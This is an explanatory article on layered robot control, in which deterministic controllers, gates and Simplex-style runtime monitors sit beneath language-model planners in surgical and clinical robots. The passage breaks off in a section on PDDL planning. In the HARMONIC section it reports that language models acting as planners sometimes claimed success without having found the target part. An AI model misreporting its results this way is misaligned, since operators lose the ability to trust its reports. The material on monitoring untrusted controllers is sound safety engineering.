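# Deterministic control layers beneath language-model planners in surgical, laboratory and clinical robots

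## What is a reactive control layer, and where does it sit beneath a language model?

Some surgical, laboratory and clinical robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to continue it, reads the request and chooses what the robot should do next. The model usually controls the motors only indirectly, through layers of more conventional engineering. Among these, the reactive control layer responds to current sensor readings using fixed rules or control laws, with no language model inside. For example, it might correct a joint's position a thousand times a second, keep a surgical tool pivoting about the incision, or cut the power when a sensor board stops sending data. Designers count on this layer to limit the harm when a language model produces confident nonsense, as sometimes happens.

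### The parts and their speeds

The language-model planner sits at the top and chooses the next step, or a sequence of steps, but does not drive the motors. It usually chooses among skills, which are prewritten robot actions that it calls by name, such as "track the left tool", and that have a few adjustable parameters. A running skill sends targets to a motion controller, the software that works out how each joint must move to reach them. Below that, motor drives supply current to the motors. A stop circuit runs alongside these layers and can cut motor power regardless of what the software is doing.

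The da Vinci Research Kit is an open-source controller for retired da Vinci surgical robots, and more than 40 institutions have installed it. It is a convenient example because its designers have published details of nearly every level. *Software Architecture of the da Vinci Research Kit*, by Chen, Deguet and colleagues, describes the original version, and *dVRK-Si*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), describes the controller for later arms. *ChatGPT-Enabled daVinci Surgical Robot Prototype* (2023) reports an experiment in which a group at Wayne State University put ChatGPT on top of the same kit. Together, the three papers give a speed for almost every level.

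| Level | Typical rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner | one reply in 1–2 seconds | *ChatGPT-Enabled daVinci Surgical Robot Prototype* |
| Skill | no fixed rate; lasts as long as the movement | – |
| Motion controller (geometry, robot state) | 1,000 cycles a second | Chen and colleagues |
| Joint controller | 3,000 a second on the original kit, 1,500 by default on the newer one | Chen and colleagues; Xu and colleagues |
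| Motor drive (current) | 72,000 a second | Xu and colleagues |
| Stop circuit | no cycle; acts when a condition fails | Xu and colleagues |

Such machines commonly make a thousand corrections a second. The Raven II, another research robot for keyhole surgery, runs its control loop at that rate, and so does the needle-placing robot in *CRANE* (2019). The figure at the top of the table is less firm. It comes from GPT-3.5 over an internet connection in 2023, and the same group got a command from a much smaller model on a local graphics card in an average of 300 milliseconds. Even so, a control loop running 1,000 times a second completes about 300 cycles in that time.

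### One instruction on its way down

During keyhole surgery, a surgeon might say "move the camera closer to the instrument". The camera is an endoscope, often a rigid tube inserted through a small opening. *Robotic Endoscope Control via Autonomous Instrument Tracking* (2021) gives "focus the camera on my right instrument" as a typical request. No single publication documents every step from the spoken request to the motors, so this account combines details from several robots.

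Speech recognition turns the sentence into text for the planner. In the Wayne State prototype, the prompt also includes a list of permitted commands, each with a two-letter code, such as TR for "track right". The model replies with a code, and a short script changes any reply that isn't on the list to "not valid". The model receives no joint angles, forces or live images, and it can only change which command runs. A designer can put a gate at this boundary, which is a rule-based check that passes or blocks a proposed step. The prototype checks only whether the command exists. The whole chain responded correctly to 94.2% of 275 spoken sentences. In a few of the failures, the surgeon asked the camera to track a tool and the system returned the command to keep a point in view, which is equally valid.

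A planner can also receive more information. *EndoNav* (Mao, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a written description of one patient's nasal anatomy, which its software derives from a CT scan. The model identifies the structure the surgeon means and describes, along three anatomical directions, roughly where the endoscope tip should go.

One level down, "closer" has to become a place. In EndoNav a fixed mapping converts each of the model's phrases into a numerical interval, and the dimensions of the patient's own nasal cavity scale it, which yields a box in space. The software then samples possible viewpoints inside the box and scores each one:

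score = ½ · alignment + ½ · framing, where framing = 1 / (1 + Δx + Δy)

Alignment measures how squarely the camera faces the target. Δx and Δy are the width and height the target would have in the image, so the framing term rises as the target appears smaller. The fixed code therefore favours camera positions farther from the target within the region the language model supplies, which a surgeon who said "closer" might not expect. A path search then looks for a route through the free space, using only points that keep a minimum clearance from tissue. The language model cannot change this clearance. All of this has so far run in simulation.

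The motion controller receives the target but not the sentence. Its inputs are the joint angles, the requested motion of the tip and the position of the incision, which is the fixed point about which the shaft must pivot, called the remote centre of motion. *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (2026) describes a controller that splits the requested tip velocity into a part along the shaft and a part across it, then computes how the robot's wrist must move outside the body. Along the shaft, moving the wrist in by one centimetre moves the tip in by one centimetre. Across it, the shaft acts as a lever. If the shaft reaches a depth d inside the patient and a length h remains outside, moving the tip sideways at speed v requires the outer end to move the opposite way at v · h/d. With 5 centimetres inside and 25 outside, the outer end moves five times as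 fast as the tip. The controller can use any joint speeds that keep the pivot fixed. On the da Vinci arms, a mechanical linkage rather than the controller holds the pivot in place.

Each joint controller handles one joint. It compares the commanded angle with the measured one and computes a correction from the difference, e, most often by the formula that engineers call PID (proportional, integral, derivative):

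u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫ e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term is proportional to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The result, u, becomes a target for the motor current. The drive measures the current and adjusts the voltage pulses to match the target. It shuts its channel down if the current strays from the target or the electronics overheat.

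The stop circuit uses the least information of any layer. On the newer da Vinci kit, interlocks (conditions that must hold before the motors can run) force every drive off when the supply voltage falls too low, communication with the arm fails, or a watchdog timer runs out because the control computer has stopped sending commands. A separate safety chain can block the 48-volt motor supply. These circuits can only remove power, so they cannot steer the arm.

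In one set of experiments, a human operator took about 7.4 seconds on average to bring an endoscope in on a chosen region. In that time, a joint controller running at 3,000 cycles a second makes about 22,000 corrections, while the planner makes one decision.

### Reactive, deterministic, rule-based, classical

"Reactive" and "deterministic" describe different properties of the layers under the planner. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, uses "reactive" for control algorithms that map sensors directly onto actuators with little or no stored memory. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. A PID controller can therefore be deterministic and still produce different currents from two identical readings, because its integral term stores the effect of earlier readings. A language model in normal use is not deterministic, since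 it draws each next word at random from a probability distribution.

A program is rule-based when a person wrote its conditions. Gat's mobile robot Alfred, which competed in a 1993 contest, ran a block of such rules at all times. It backed up after a collision, stopped for an obstacle close ahead, slowed for one further off, and otherwise sped up gradually. Classical control, such as PID, computes the size of a correction from a formula instead of using a list of cases.

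A system can have some of these properties without the others. EndoNav's path search is deterministic because it gives the same route for the same map, but it is not reactive because it works out the whole route before the endoscope moves. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned policy, a network trained on 235 human demonstrations, about forty minutes of recording, to steer an endoscope from the current pair of stereo images and a spoken instruction. The network is reactive in Gat's sense because it keeps no record of earlier frames. It is probably deterministic too, since the design includes no random draw after training, but it learned its behaviour from the demonstrations and has no hand-written rules. On a model abdomen, it succeeded in all ten attempts at bringing the camera in on a working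 region but only five of ten at levelling the horizon. The researchers attribute part of its difficulty with searching and tracking to the lack of memory.

A program can behave the same way every time and still be wrong. Gat describes a simple loop that follows a wall by keeping a constant sonar distance from it. If the robot turns too far towards the wall, the sound glances away and the wall appears very distant, so the loop always turns the robot further in, towards a collision. In the da Vinci kit, a joint can seem to have jumped when a sensor board in the arm restarts and its position counters reset. Even a flawless PID controller would then apply force to correct a movement that never happened, so the kit's designers added an interlock for that condition.

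Not all published designs require the lower layer to be deterministic. *Bridging Intelligence and Instinct* (Zhang and Lu, 2023) proposes a language-model "brain" above an "instinct" layer that avoids obstacles and can reject commands, and it allows either a trained model or a traditional method to do the checking. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent design, recommends pairing a language-model planner with specialised controllers that have learned by trial and error or from demonstrations. A diagram with a "safety layer" beneath a language model therefore does not show what kind of program that layer is.

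### Where the arrangement comes from

The idea of putting fast, simple control beneath slow planning is about forty years old. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers built mobile robots on the sense-plan-act pattern, in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to work out a complete plan, and an executor ran it. According to Gat, this caused problems because the world could change while the planner was still computing, and one step with an unexpected outcome left all the later steps running in the wrong situation. Researchers had to chase their robots to reach the emergency stop button when plans failed in these ways.

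Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided robot control into layers, each a complete behaviour connecting sensors to motors. Level 0 avoided contact with objects, level 1 wandered about, level 2 headed for distant places that looked reachable, and the list ran up to level 7, which reasoned about how objects behave. Engineers would build level 0, debug it thoroughly and never change it again. A higher layer acted by suppressing signals in the layers below and substituting its own, hence the name "subsumption architecture". If the higher layer was late, the lower ones still produced sensible behaviour.

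Brooks's scheme produced fast, nimble robots, but then progress seemed to stall. Its most ambitious robot, the can-collecting Herbert, has no recorded flawless run. When layers conflict in this scheme, the higher one wins. Gat also quotes Hartley and Pipitone, who tried the method and found that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. Their 1991 criticism seems stronger now, because designers who put a safety layer beneath a language model keep Brooks's idea of a bottom layer that never stops running but give that layer priority.

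By the early 1990s at least three groups, working more or less independently, had arrived at a three-layer compromise. In Gat's terms, a controller runs the feedback loops, a sequencer picks which loop to run and with what parameters, and a deliberator handles slow work such as route planning. The work is divided according to how each layer uses memory. The controller keeps almost none, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions. Gat requires the controller to finish each cycle within a short, fixed time and to detect its own failures so that the layers above can respond. The deliberator may take as long as it needs, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before the deliberator produces a result.

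A language model can serve as the deliberator fairly easily, and two systems from Google researchers used one this way in 2022. SayCan gave the model a fixed list of skills. The model scored how useful each skill would be for the request, a separately trained function scored how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current situation, and the robot ran the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Code as Policies had the model write short Python programs that called perception and control functions, so a plan could contain loops, conditions and arithmetic. Those models are long out of date, but the division of labour is still recognisable in the Wayne State prototype, with its list of codes, and in EndoNav.

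### When one network produces the motion itself

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns images and an instruction directly into robot motions, with no boundary between planner and skill. The name comes from Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023. The endoscope network of Rodriguez and colleagues works similarly on a small scale, although they do not use the label and mention larger vision-language-action models as future work. Their network outputs ten steps at a time, each consisting of a three-dimensional displacement of the endoscope tip and a change in roll.

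A skill-calling planner passes down a named step such as TR, which a script can look up in a list and a nurse could read aloud. The network instead passes down a motion, such as a millimetre forward and half a degree of roll. A gate has no named step to test, and whether the motion is acceptable depends entirely on where the endoscope is at that moment. Mixed designs also exist. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns strategies for moving the camera and leaves the execution to a separate controller.

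A fixed layer can still sit beneath such a network, but it has to check the motion itself, as a safety filter does when it changes a proposed movement just enough to keep the machine within its limits. The endoscope platform's controller already does something similar by enforcing the pivot at the incision when a person steers with a joystick. Like the joystick, the network outputs a tip movement and a roll, so the same constraint can apply to it.

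## Why not let the language model control the machine directly?

Since a small network can already steer an endoscope directly, a designer could in principle connect a large model to the motors and leave out most of what lies between. The usual argument against doing so has five premises:

1. A large language model answers too slowly to manage contact with tissue or glassware.
2. Its answer can change when nothing relevant in the situation has changed.
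3. Nobody can test or inspect it thoroughly enough to rule out dangerous answers.
4. Some physical harm is permanent.
5. A small component that engineers can check is able to limit what a large unchecked one does.

Designers conclude that the language model may propose actions, but a simpler system should decide whether the machine carries them out. This argument doesn't depend on the model's speed, though people tend to mention that first. Even a fast, consistent model would be a poor choice for sole control of a scalpel if nobody could verify it.

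### Speed and variation

If the planner takes 10 seconds to decide while the tool keeps moving at 5 mm/s, the tool travels 50 mm, about the width of three fingers. A controller running at 1,000 cycles a second makes 10,000 corrections in the same period, and the tool moves only 0.005 mm between corrections. A faster planner would reduce the distance, but at the reply times that the Wayne State group measured, the tool would still travel between 1.5 and 10 mm.

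A designer can have the tool stop while the planner computes, which avoids most of the danger but loses time. But the patient keeps breathing during the wait, and a flask on a hotplate keeps heating, so something still has to respond, even if it only holds a position or limits a force.

A designer can reduce variation by making the model always pick its likeliest next word, but the model remains sensitive to phrasing. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that minor changes in the wording or order of a prompt can produce qualitatively different responses. They add that asking for a behaviour in a prompt does not guarantee it. Training on human preferences has a similar limit, because the training examples cover only a sparse sample of the situations the model will meet. Writing "never move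 towards the artery" in a prompt therefore makes the model likely to comply, whereas a motion controller can enforce the limit.

### How much testing would show

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a robot completes 500 trials without a failure, the result supports, with 95% confidence, only the claim that its failure rate is below about 0.6%. A hospital that used the robot 500 times a year could see three failures annually, which would still be consistent with the test results.

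For a machine that runs continuously, engineers usually work with a failure rate per hour, λ. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides, gives the most common formula for the probability of running for a time t without failure:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

With the same 5% threshold, the test time needed without a dangerous failure is t ≈ 3/λ, where λ is the failure rate to be ruled out. To support a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, similar to the limits in industrial safety standards, testers would need about 30 million hours without one. Running day and night, this would take one machine about 3,400 years, or a thousand machines nearly three and a half years. Strictly speaking, the count starts again when the supplier updates the model.

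Even these figures overstate what testing can show, because they hold only if the trials resemble real use. Engineers can avoid this problem for a small controller by proving properties of its equations. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) acknowledge notable attempts at such proofs for large neural networks, but find that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees.

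How much an unproven failure rate matters depends on the harm a failure can do. A person who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a surgeon who cuts a bile duct cannot undo the cut. Xu describes agents that run read-only queries with little checking but verify irreversible operations further or ask a human to approve them. A robot that only moves a camera may therefore need quite different safeguards from one that cuts, even with the same planner.

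### A trusted fallback beneath an untrusted controller

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which comes from control engineering that predates language models. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct, but cannot prove the same of a complicated fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter any item, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, no matter what does the fast sorting, and Sha notes that this would be true even if a human did it.

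A correct steering command is often harder to recognise than a correctly sorted list. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would leave the machine in. The command runs if a simple, trusted controller could still recover from that state.

The Simplex architecture has an untrusted controller that does the job well, a trusted fallback that does it safely, and a monitor that switches between them. In a robot with a language-model planner, the untrusted part would include the planner and any learned skills it calls. The monitor uses two sets of states. The safe set contains the states the designer has declared acceptable. A second set, within the first, contains the states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so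 it is in the safe set, but no brakes could stop it in time, so it is outside the second set.

The monitor must therefore switch before the machine leaves the recoverable region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks that region by the furthest the state could move before the next check. For a tool approaching tissue that it must not touch, the rule comes out as:

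switch when d ≤ v²/(2a) + v·T

The fallback takes over when the distance to the tissue, d, falls to v²/(2a) + vT, where v is the highest permitted speed, a the braking deceleration and T the time between checks. At 5 mm/s, with braking at 100 mm/s² and a check every millisecond, the tool needs 0.125 mm to stop and moves another 0.005 mm before the next check, so the fallback takes over at 0.13 mm. If the monitor were a language model that took 10 seconds per check, the margin would be just over 50 mm and the tool could hardly approach anything, so a planner that slow needs a separate, fast monitor.

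The designer also has to decide when the monitor should hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, control may switch back and forth repeatedly at the boundary, which wears out actuators and makes motion jerky. Other monitors keep the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

Simplex belongs to a wider family of methods called runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism replaces or modifies unsafe commands while the machine is operating. The untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without having to diagnose what was wrong with the pilot.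 This independence from the controller appeals to anyone facing 30 million hours of testing, because engineers verify the fallback and monitor once, and that work remains valid when somebody replaces the controller above.

### When the guarantee holds

Simplex gives a mathematical guarantee only if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the equations describe it accurately, conditions that a hospital or laboratory may struggle to maintain. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation between model and machine invalidates the guarantee. If the tissue is stiffer than the designer assumed, or has moved since the last scan, the calculated stopping distance may be useless.

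The trusted parts must also actually run. Sha asks that the simple part be protected from corruption by faults in the complex software, always meet its deadlines, and keep working through every fault the designer planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes the monitor or the fallback. One remedy is to use separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes moving both the monitor and the fallback onto a dedicated chip, away from the processor that runs the complex controller, and mentions pacemakers among the earlier uses of Simplex.

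Finding the recoverable region is itself a research problem. It takes one line of algebra for a tool and a flat boundary, but the calculation may be intractable for a many-jointed arm among soft organs, and approximations tend to be so conservative that they rule out useful work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats describing this region as the main constraint on safe switching. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check proposed commands as the system runs instead of proving the fallback safe in advance.

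A guarantee also does no good if people switch off the system that provides it. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to disable it. The system's requirements accordingly put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Surgical staff would presumably also disable a control layer that froze the robot whenever a shadow crossed the lens.

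### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, is the best-known medical case for independent safety hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs its history from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had earlier helped build the Therac-20, which had a computer for convenience but could run without it. The Therac-20 kept its mechanical interlocks and had independent circuits monitoring the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection. Eleven Therac-25 machines went into use, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

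On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The program had already read the first entry. One part of it kept the X-ray settings, which use a much stronger beam, while another moved the turntable to the position for electrons. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment. The same sequence killed a second patient at the clinic that spring.

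Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked after a Therac-20 used for teaching. Whenever a new class began, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that students were editing the settings in odd ways and triggering the same bug that had killed people in Texas. On his machine, the bug had been only a nuisance for years because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

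That is close to a controlled comparison, but it supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Both machines had the bug, and leaving out the circuits allowed it to harm the patient. The comparison also covers only the Tyler fault. A different software defect caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The Therac-25 did have an interlock that cut the beam, but it acted about 0.3 seconds after the overdose began, which was too late.

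Many of the other causes of the Therac-25 accidents were organisational. AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors and gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, without justification. After an earlier accident, the company replaced a switch, claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude, and kept telling hospitals that overdoses were impossible. It also cited 2,700 hours of testing, but these were actually hours of use. Even if no failures had occurred in that time, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at one every 900 hours. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident.

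The eventual repairs to the Therac-25 included a hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single dangerous pulse. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, inspectors found no faulty path through the 1980s code that controlled beam scanning and energy, but the code was too complex for them to be confident that none existed, so AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The same reasoning applies to letting a language model control a machine directly.

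The faulty Therac-25 program was conventional, hand-written code, the kind that designers now place beneath language models because they trust it. Leveson and Turner conclude that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe, and they accept that some of the protection can be software. Keeping the protection separate from the program it guards matters more than whether it is hardware or software. Leveson's retrospective *The Therac-25*, written three decades later, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

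### The case for learned control

People who favour end-to-end learning, in which one network turns images into motion, reasonably object that a rule needs quantities that a programmer can name and a sensor can measure. Tissue stretches, bleeds and differs between patients, and a network trained on enough demonstrations may handle variation that no one would think to write a rule for.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to safety in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. They grant that classical methods give strong assurances about collisions and forces. But other hazards, such as handing peanuts to someone with an allergy or an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, depend on what objects mean. Such cases are endless, so nobody can list them all in advance. A hospital robot could likewise stay within every force limit and still deliver the wrong patient's medicine.

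Layers also lose information and introduce errors, as EndoNav's viewpoint score can when a surgeon says "closer". A network trained on surgeons' own camera movements would avoid errors in the scoring formula because it would not use one.

This argument supports using learned skills more than it supports removing the control layer beneath them. Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks for flexibility in steering groups of F-16s, and added runtime checks that provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. When no formula can express a safety limit, designers can use a second model as the check, as Ramnauth and colleagues do with conversational systems for autism therapy and schools. They say their framework provides no absolute formal guarantee. A check that covers many hazards but enforces limits weakly may be the best available for hazards that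 depend on meaning, but it is a poor replacement for a force limit that already works.

### What better models change

Language models can still be too slow to control a machine directly, although faster hardware and smaller models weaken this objection, especially for routine motion, as do networks that output movements without writing a sentence first. Sinha and colleagues report that many robot models are still too large to run on the robot and depend on remote servers. Xu describes how a planner can become more reliable by comparing several answers or backtracking, which takes time. A more reliable planner may well be slower, particularly on hard decisions.

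Better models should also respond more consistently to rewording, which weakens the premise about variation. They help much less with verification, and in one respect make it harder, because rarer failures take longer to find. If the old planner failed once in 500 trials and the new one fails once in 50,000, testers need about 150,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate the improvement, and by then the supplier has probably released another planner. A good planner will cause permanent harm less often, but it cannot make that harm reversible.

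The premise about small checked components does not depend on the planner's quality, but those components cover only some hazards. As planners take on more varied work, more of the risk is likely to come from hazards that depend on what an action means, which a force or distance limit cannot detect. The planner's quality matters a great deal for those hazards. Hobbs and colleagues argue strongly for runtime assurance, but they intend it to add to confidence in the main controller and say it cannot replace that confidence.

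## How is responsibility divided between the planner and the layers below?

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to fetch a vial of a particular drug from the pharmacy. The request requires several decisions: which vial she means, which way to go, how fast to pass people in the corridor, how hard to grip the glass, and when to stop. A force limit can't identify the drug, and a language model is too slow to control the grip. The designer has to assign each decision to a layer and settle what happens when two layers conflict.

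### Criteria for drawing the line

*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) describes how layered designs usually run decision making slowest and feedback control fastest. A decision that may need to change before the planner can respond therefore belongs in a lower layer, even if the planner has a better model of the situation.

A lower layer also needs a condition that it can check against measured or stored values, such as a grip force below 5 newtons. Designers can turn some requirements that depend on meaning into such conditions. For example, once a pharmacy puts barcodes on its vials, a lower layer can partly check whether a drug is the right one by comparing two numbers.

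A decision needs less checking before the robot acts if its effects can be reversed. A robot that takes the wrong corridor can turn back. If it brings the wrong vial, a check at the bedside can still catch the mistake before anyone injects the drug.

The division also depends on the kind of knowledge each decision requires. In *HARMONIC*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2024) give the example of the command "pick up a screwdriver." The upper layer decides that the robot needs the screwdriver, while the lower layer finds it, works out its position and orientation, and computes the gripper's path. *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021) divides the work more finely. The mission layer holds the goal, such as serving a customer, the task layer holds the way to achieve it, the skill layer holds abilities such as grasping, and the service layer gives those skills access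 to the robot. A language-model planner fits most naturally in the task layer, where the work depends mostly on knowing what things are for.

Finally, someone must be accountable for the decision. A hospital can hold a pharmacist accountable for a dispensing rule and an engineer for a force limit, but it cannot hold a language model accountable. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system for trapped-ion experiments in which the operator who writes each device's limits is responsible for keeping approvals consistent with them.

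These criteria often conflict. Choosing the vial requires understanding the request, which favours the planner, but a mistake could be permanent and a pharmacist may have to answer for it. The usual solution is for the planner to propose a choice and something else to approve it.

### HARMONIC and the cost of a misplaced decision

HARMONIC, developed mainly at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has a strategic layer that reasons about goals and a tactical layer that runs the robot. Its usual strategic layer, OntoAgent, is a symbolic program that reasons over hand-built knowledge. The 2024 version used 9,000 concepts and about 25,000 word and phrase meanings.

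The tactical layer uses a behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions that the software repeatedly evaluates from the top. Each node reports success, failure or "still running" whenever it receives a signal called a tick (*ORDER*, 2026). HARMONIC gives the branches that protect the robot priority over those that carry out the task. A translation layer converts strategic commands into settings on a shared "blackboard", which the tactical controller reads as it runs, so the robot can still avoid obstacles while the strategic layer is planning. The tactical layer is not fully deterministic, because its skill library can include learned policies and vision-language-action models.

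Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, tested this division in a shipboard repair where the robot must fetch a replacement thermostat. Two commands can send the robot towards the stores, but they assign the decision to stop to different layers. With SEARCH, the tactical layer looks for the thermostat and stops the robot on finding it. With WAYPOINT, the strategic layer has to monitor the incoming observations and send a stop command, which arrives after the robot has driven past the thermostat.

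The researchers then replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, for 60 trials in all. In half the trials the models relied on their own knowledge, and in the other half they could also retrieve written versions of OntoAgent's procedures. Without the procedures, the models chose SEARCH in 57% of trials and completed the task in 47%. With them, the figures rose to 93% and 83%. In all 15 trials where a model chose the wrong command, it failed and did not recover. In about a quarter of those, it reported success without having found the thermostat.

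The models also tended to act too early. Without the procedures, they sent the robot off in every trial before finding out which thermostat the mechanic needed and where it was, and with the procedures they still did so in 60% of trials. The researchers conclude that a symbolic system should keep authority over monitoring, diagnosis and the choice of actions, and that language models should help where language is the main difficulty.

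That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The study tested each model in only one scenario, with five trials per condition, and it defined correct performance as what OntoAgent does, which guaranteed OntoAgent a perfect score. A gate could also have refused SEARCH until the thermostat's label and location were known, and a designer could have taken WAYPOINT off the list. The researchers anticipate this kind of reply, arguing that such additions gradually rebuild what a symbolic architecture already provides, and they ask whether the result would be simpler or easier to certify. It probably would be for a robot with a dozen skills, but a gate for diagnosing an engine would need much of OntoAgent's knowledge.

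### Advise, veto, modify or replace

A layer that only advises sends the planner information and lets it decide. Advice never blocks a good plan, so it barely reduces task completion, but it improves safety only if the planner acts on it. In the HARMONIC trials, Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the procedure for fetching an object in 80% of the trials that offered it but never followed it. Advice may be enough for a crowded corridor, where ignoring it wastes a few minutes, but it is not enough for a dose limit.

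A gate can veto any step the planner proposes. This prevents every dangerous step the gate recognises, provided that stopping is safe, which it may not be halfway through moving a patient. The main drawback is false alarms. If a gate wrongly blocks a fraction f of good steps, and its errors are independent, a task of n steps runs without interruption with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. At 2% per step, a 20-step task runs without interruption only 67% of the time. The planner can try again after a refusal, which recovers some of the interrupted tasks but also gives it more chances to propose a dangerous step that the gate misses.

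A safety filter modifies the step. A robot that slows down near a person is more likely to finish its task than one that stops. The method suits quantities that can change by degrees, such as speed, force and position, but is useless for the choice of drug, which cannot be adjusted gradually. Even a small correction can change what an action does. A filter that moves the gripper two centimetres away from a nurse's hand might leave it around the neighbouring vial, so the planner needs information about the change. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists two further drawbacks: the filter has to solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs, and it can introduce chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth.

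A layer that replaces the planner's step discards it and runs its own, as the Simplex architecture does when its monitor switches to the trusted fallback. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) distinguishes monitors that define the recoverable states by a formula from those that simulate the fallback. In the simulation Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor passes the planner's command only if the fallback, starting from the state the command would produce, stays within the constraints for a fixed number of steps and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely. Replacement gives the strongest protection of the four, as long as the model of the machine is accurate. It usually does the least for the task, since a fallback that stops or retracts the arm will not deliver the vial.

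### How much the planner can express

The lower layers can only check what the planner gives them. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) lists several kinds of output that researchers have asked language models to produce, including Python scripts, formal planning languages, behaviour trees and direct robot actions. The table adds the two simplest interfaces and shows how all six apply to the vial.

| Interface | What the planner might produce | What a gate can check before motion | Main weakness |
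|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of skills | "fetch vial" | Whether the skill is on the list | Cannot express anything the designer left out |
| Typed function calls | "fetch", with a vial number and a ward | Names, types, permitted values and preconditions | A valid number can belong to the wrong vial |
| Symbolic planning problem | "Vial 4471 is in ward 3", as a goal | Whether any sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal | Someone must describe the relevant world formally |
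| Behaviour tree | "If the door is shut, wait; otherwise enter" | Structure, and whether each node is a known one | The tree may be malformed, or branch in unexpected ways |
| Free code | A program with loops and calculations | Forbidden commands, and limits during a simulated run | A test run may miss some paths through the program |
| Raw motion targets | Two millimetres forward, one degree of roll | Whether the movement stays within physical limits | The purpose of the movement is invisible |

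These categories overlap. *MedVLA* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two rows by restricting a medical robot's planner to seven functions. Most systems that generate behaviour trees have the model arrange predefined nodes, but *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) has it write both the tree and the Python code inside the nodes. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) argues that symbolic representations such as trees are more modular and easier to verify than Python programs. This seems right for trees made of tested parts, but a tree whose nodes contain new code is no easier to verify than that code.

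### Letting the model translate and a solver plan

The language model has an unusually narrow job when a task is framed as a symbolic planning problem. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built such a system for an industrial arm using the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL domain lists the possible actions, the conditions each requires and the changes each makes. For instance, "pick up the vial" might require an empty gripper and result in a full one. A PDDL problem lists the objects present, the starting situation and the goal.

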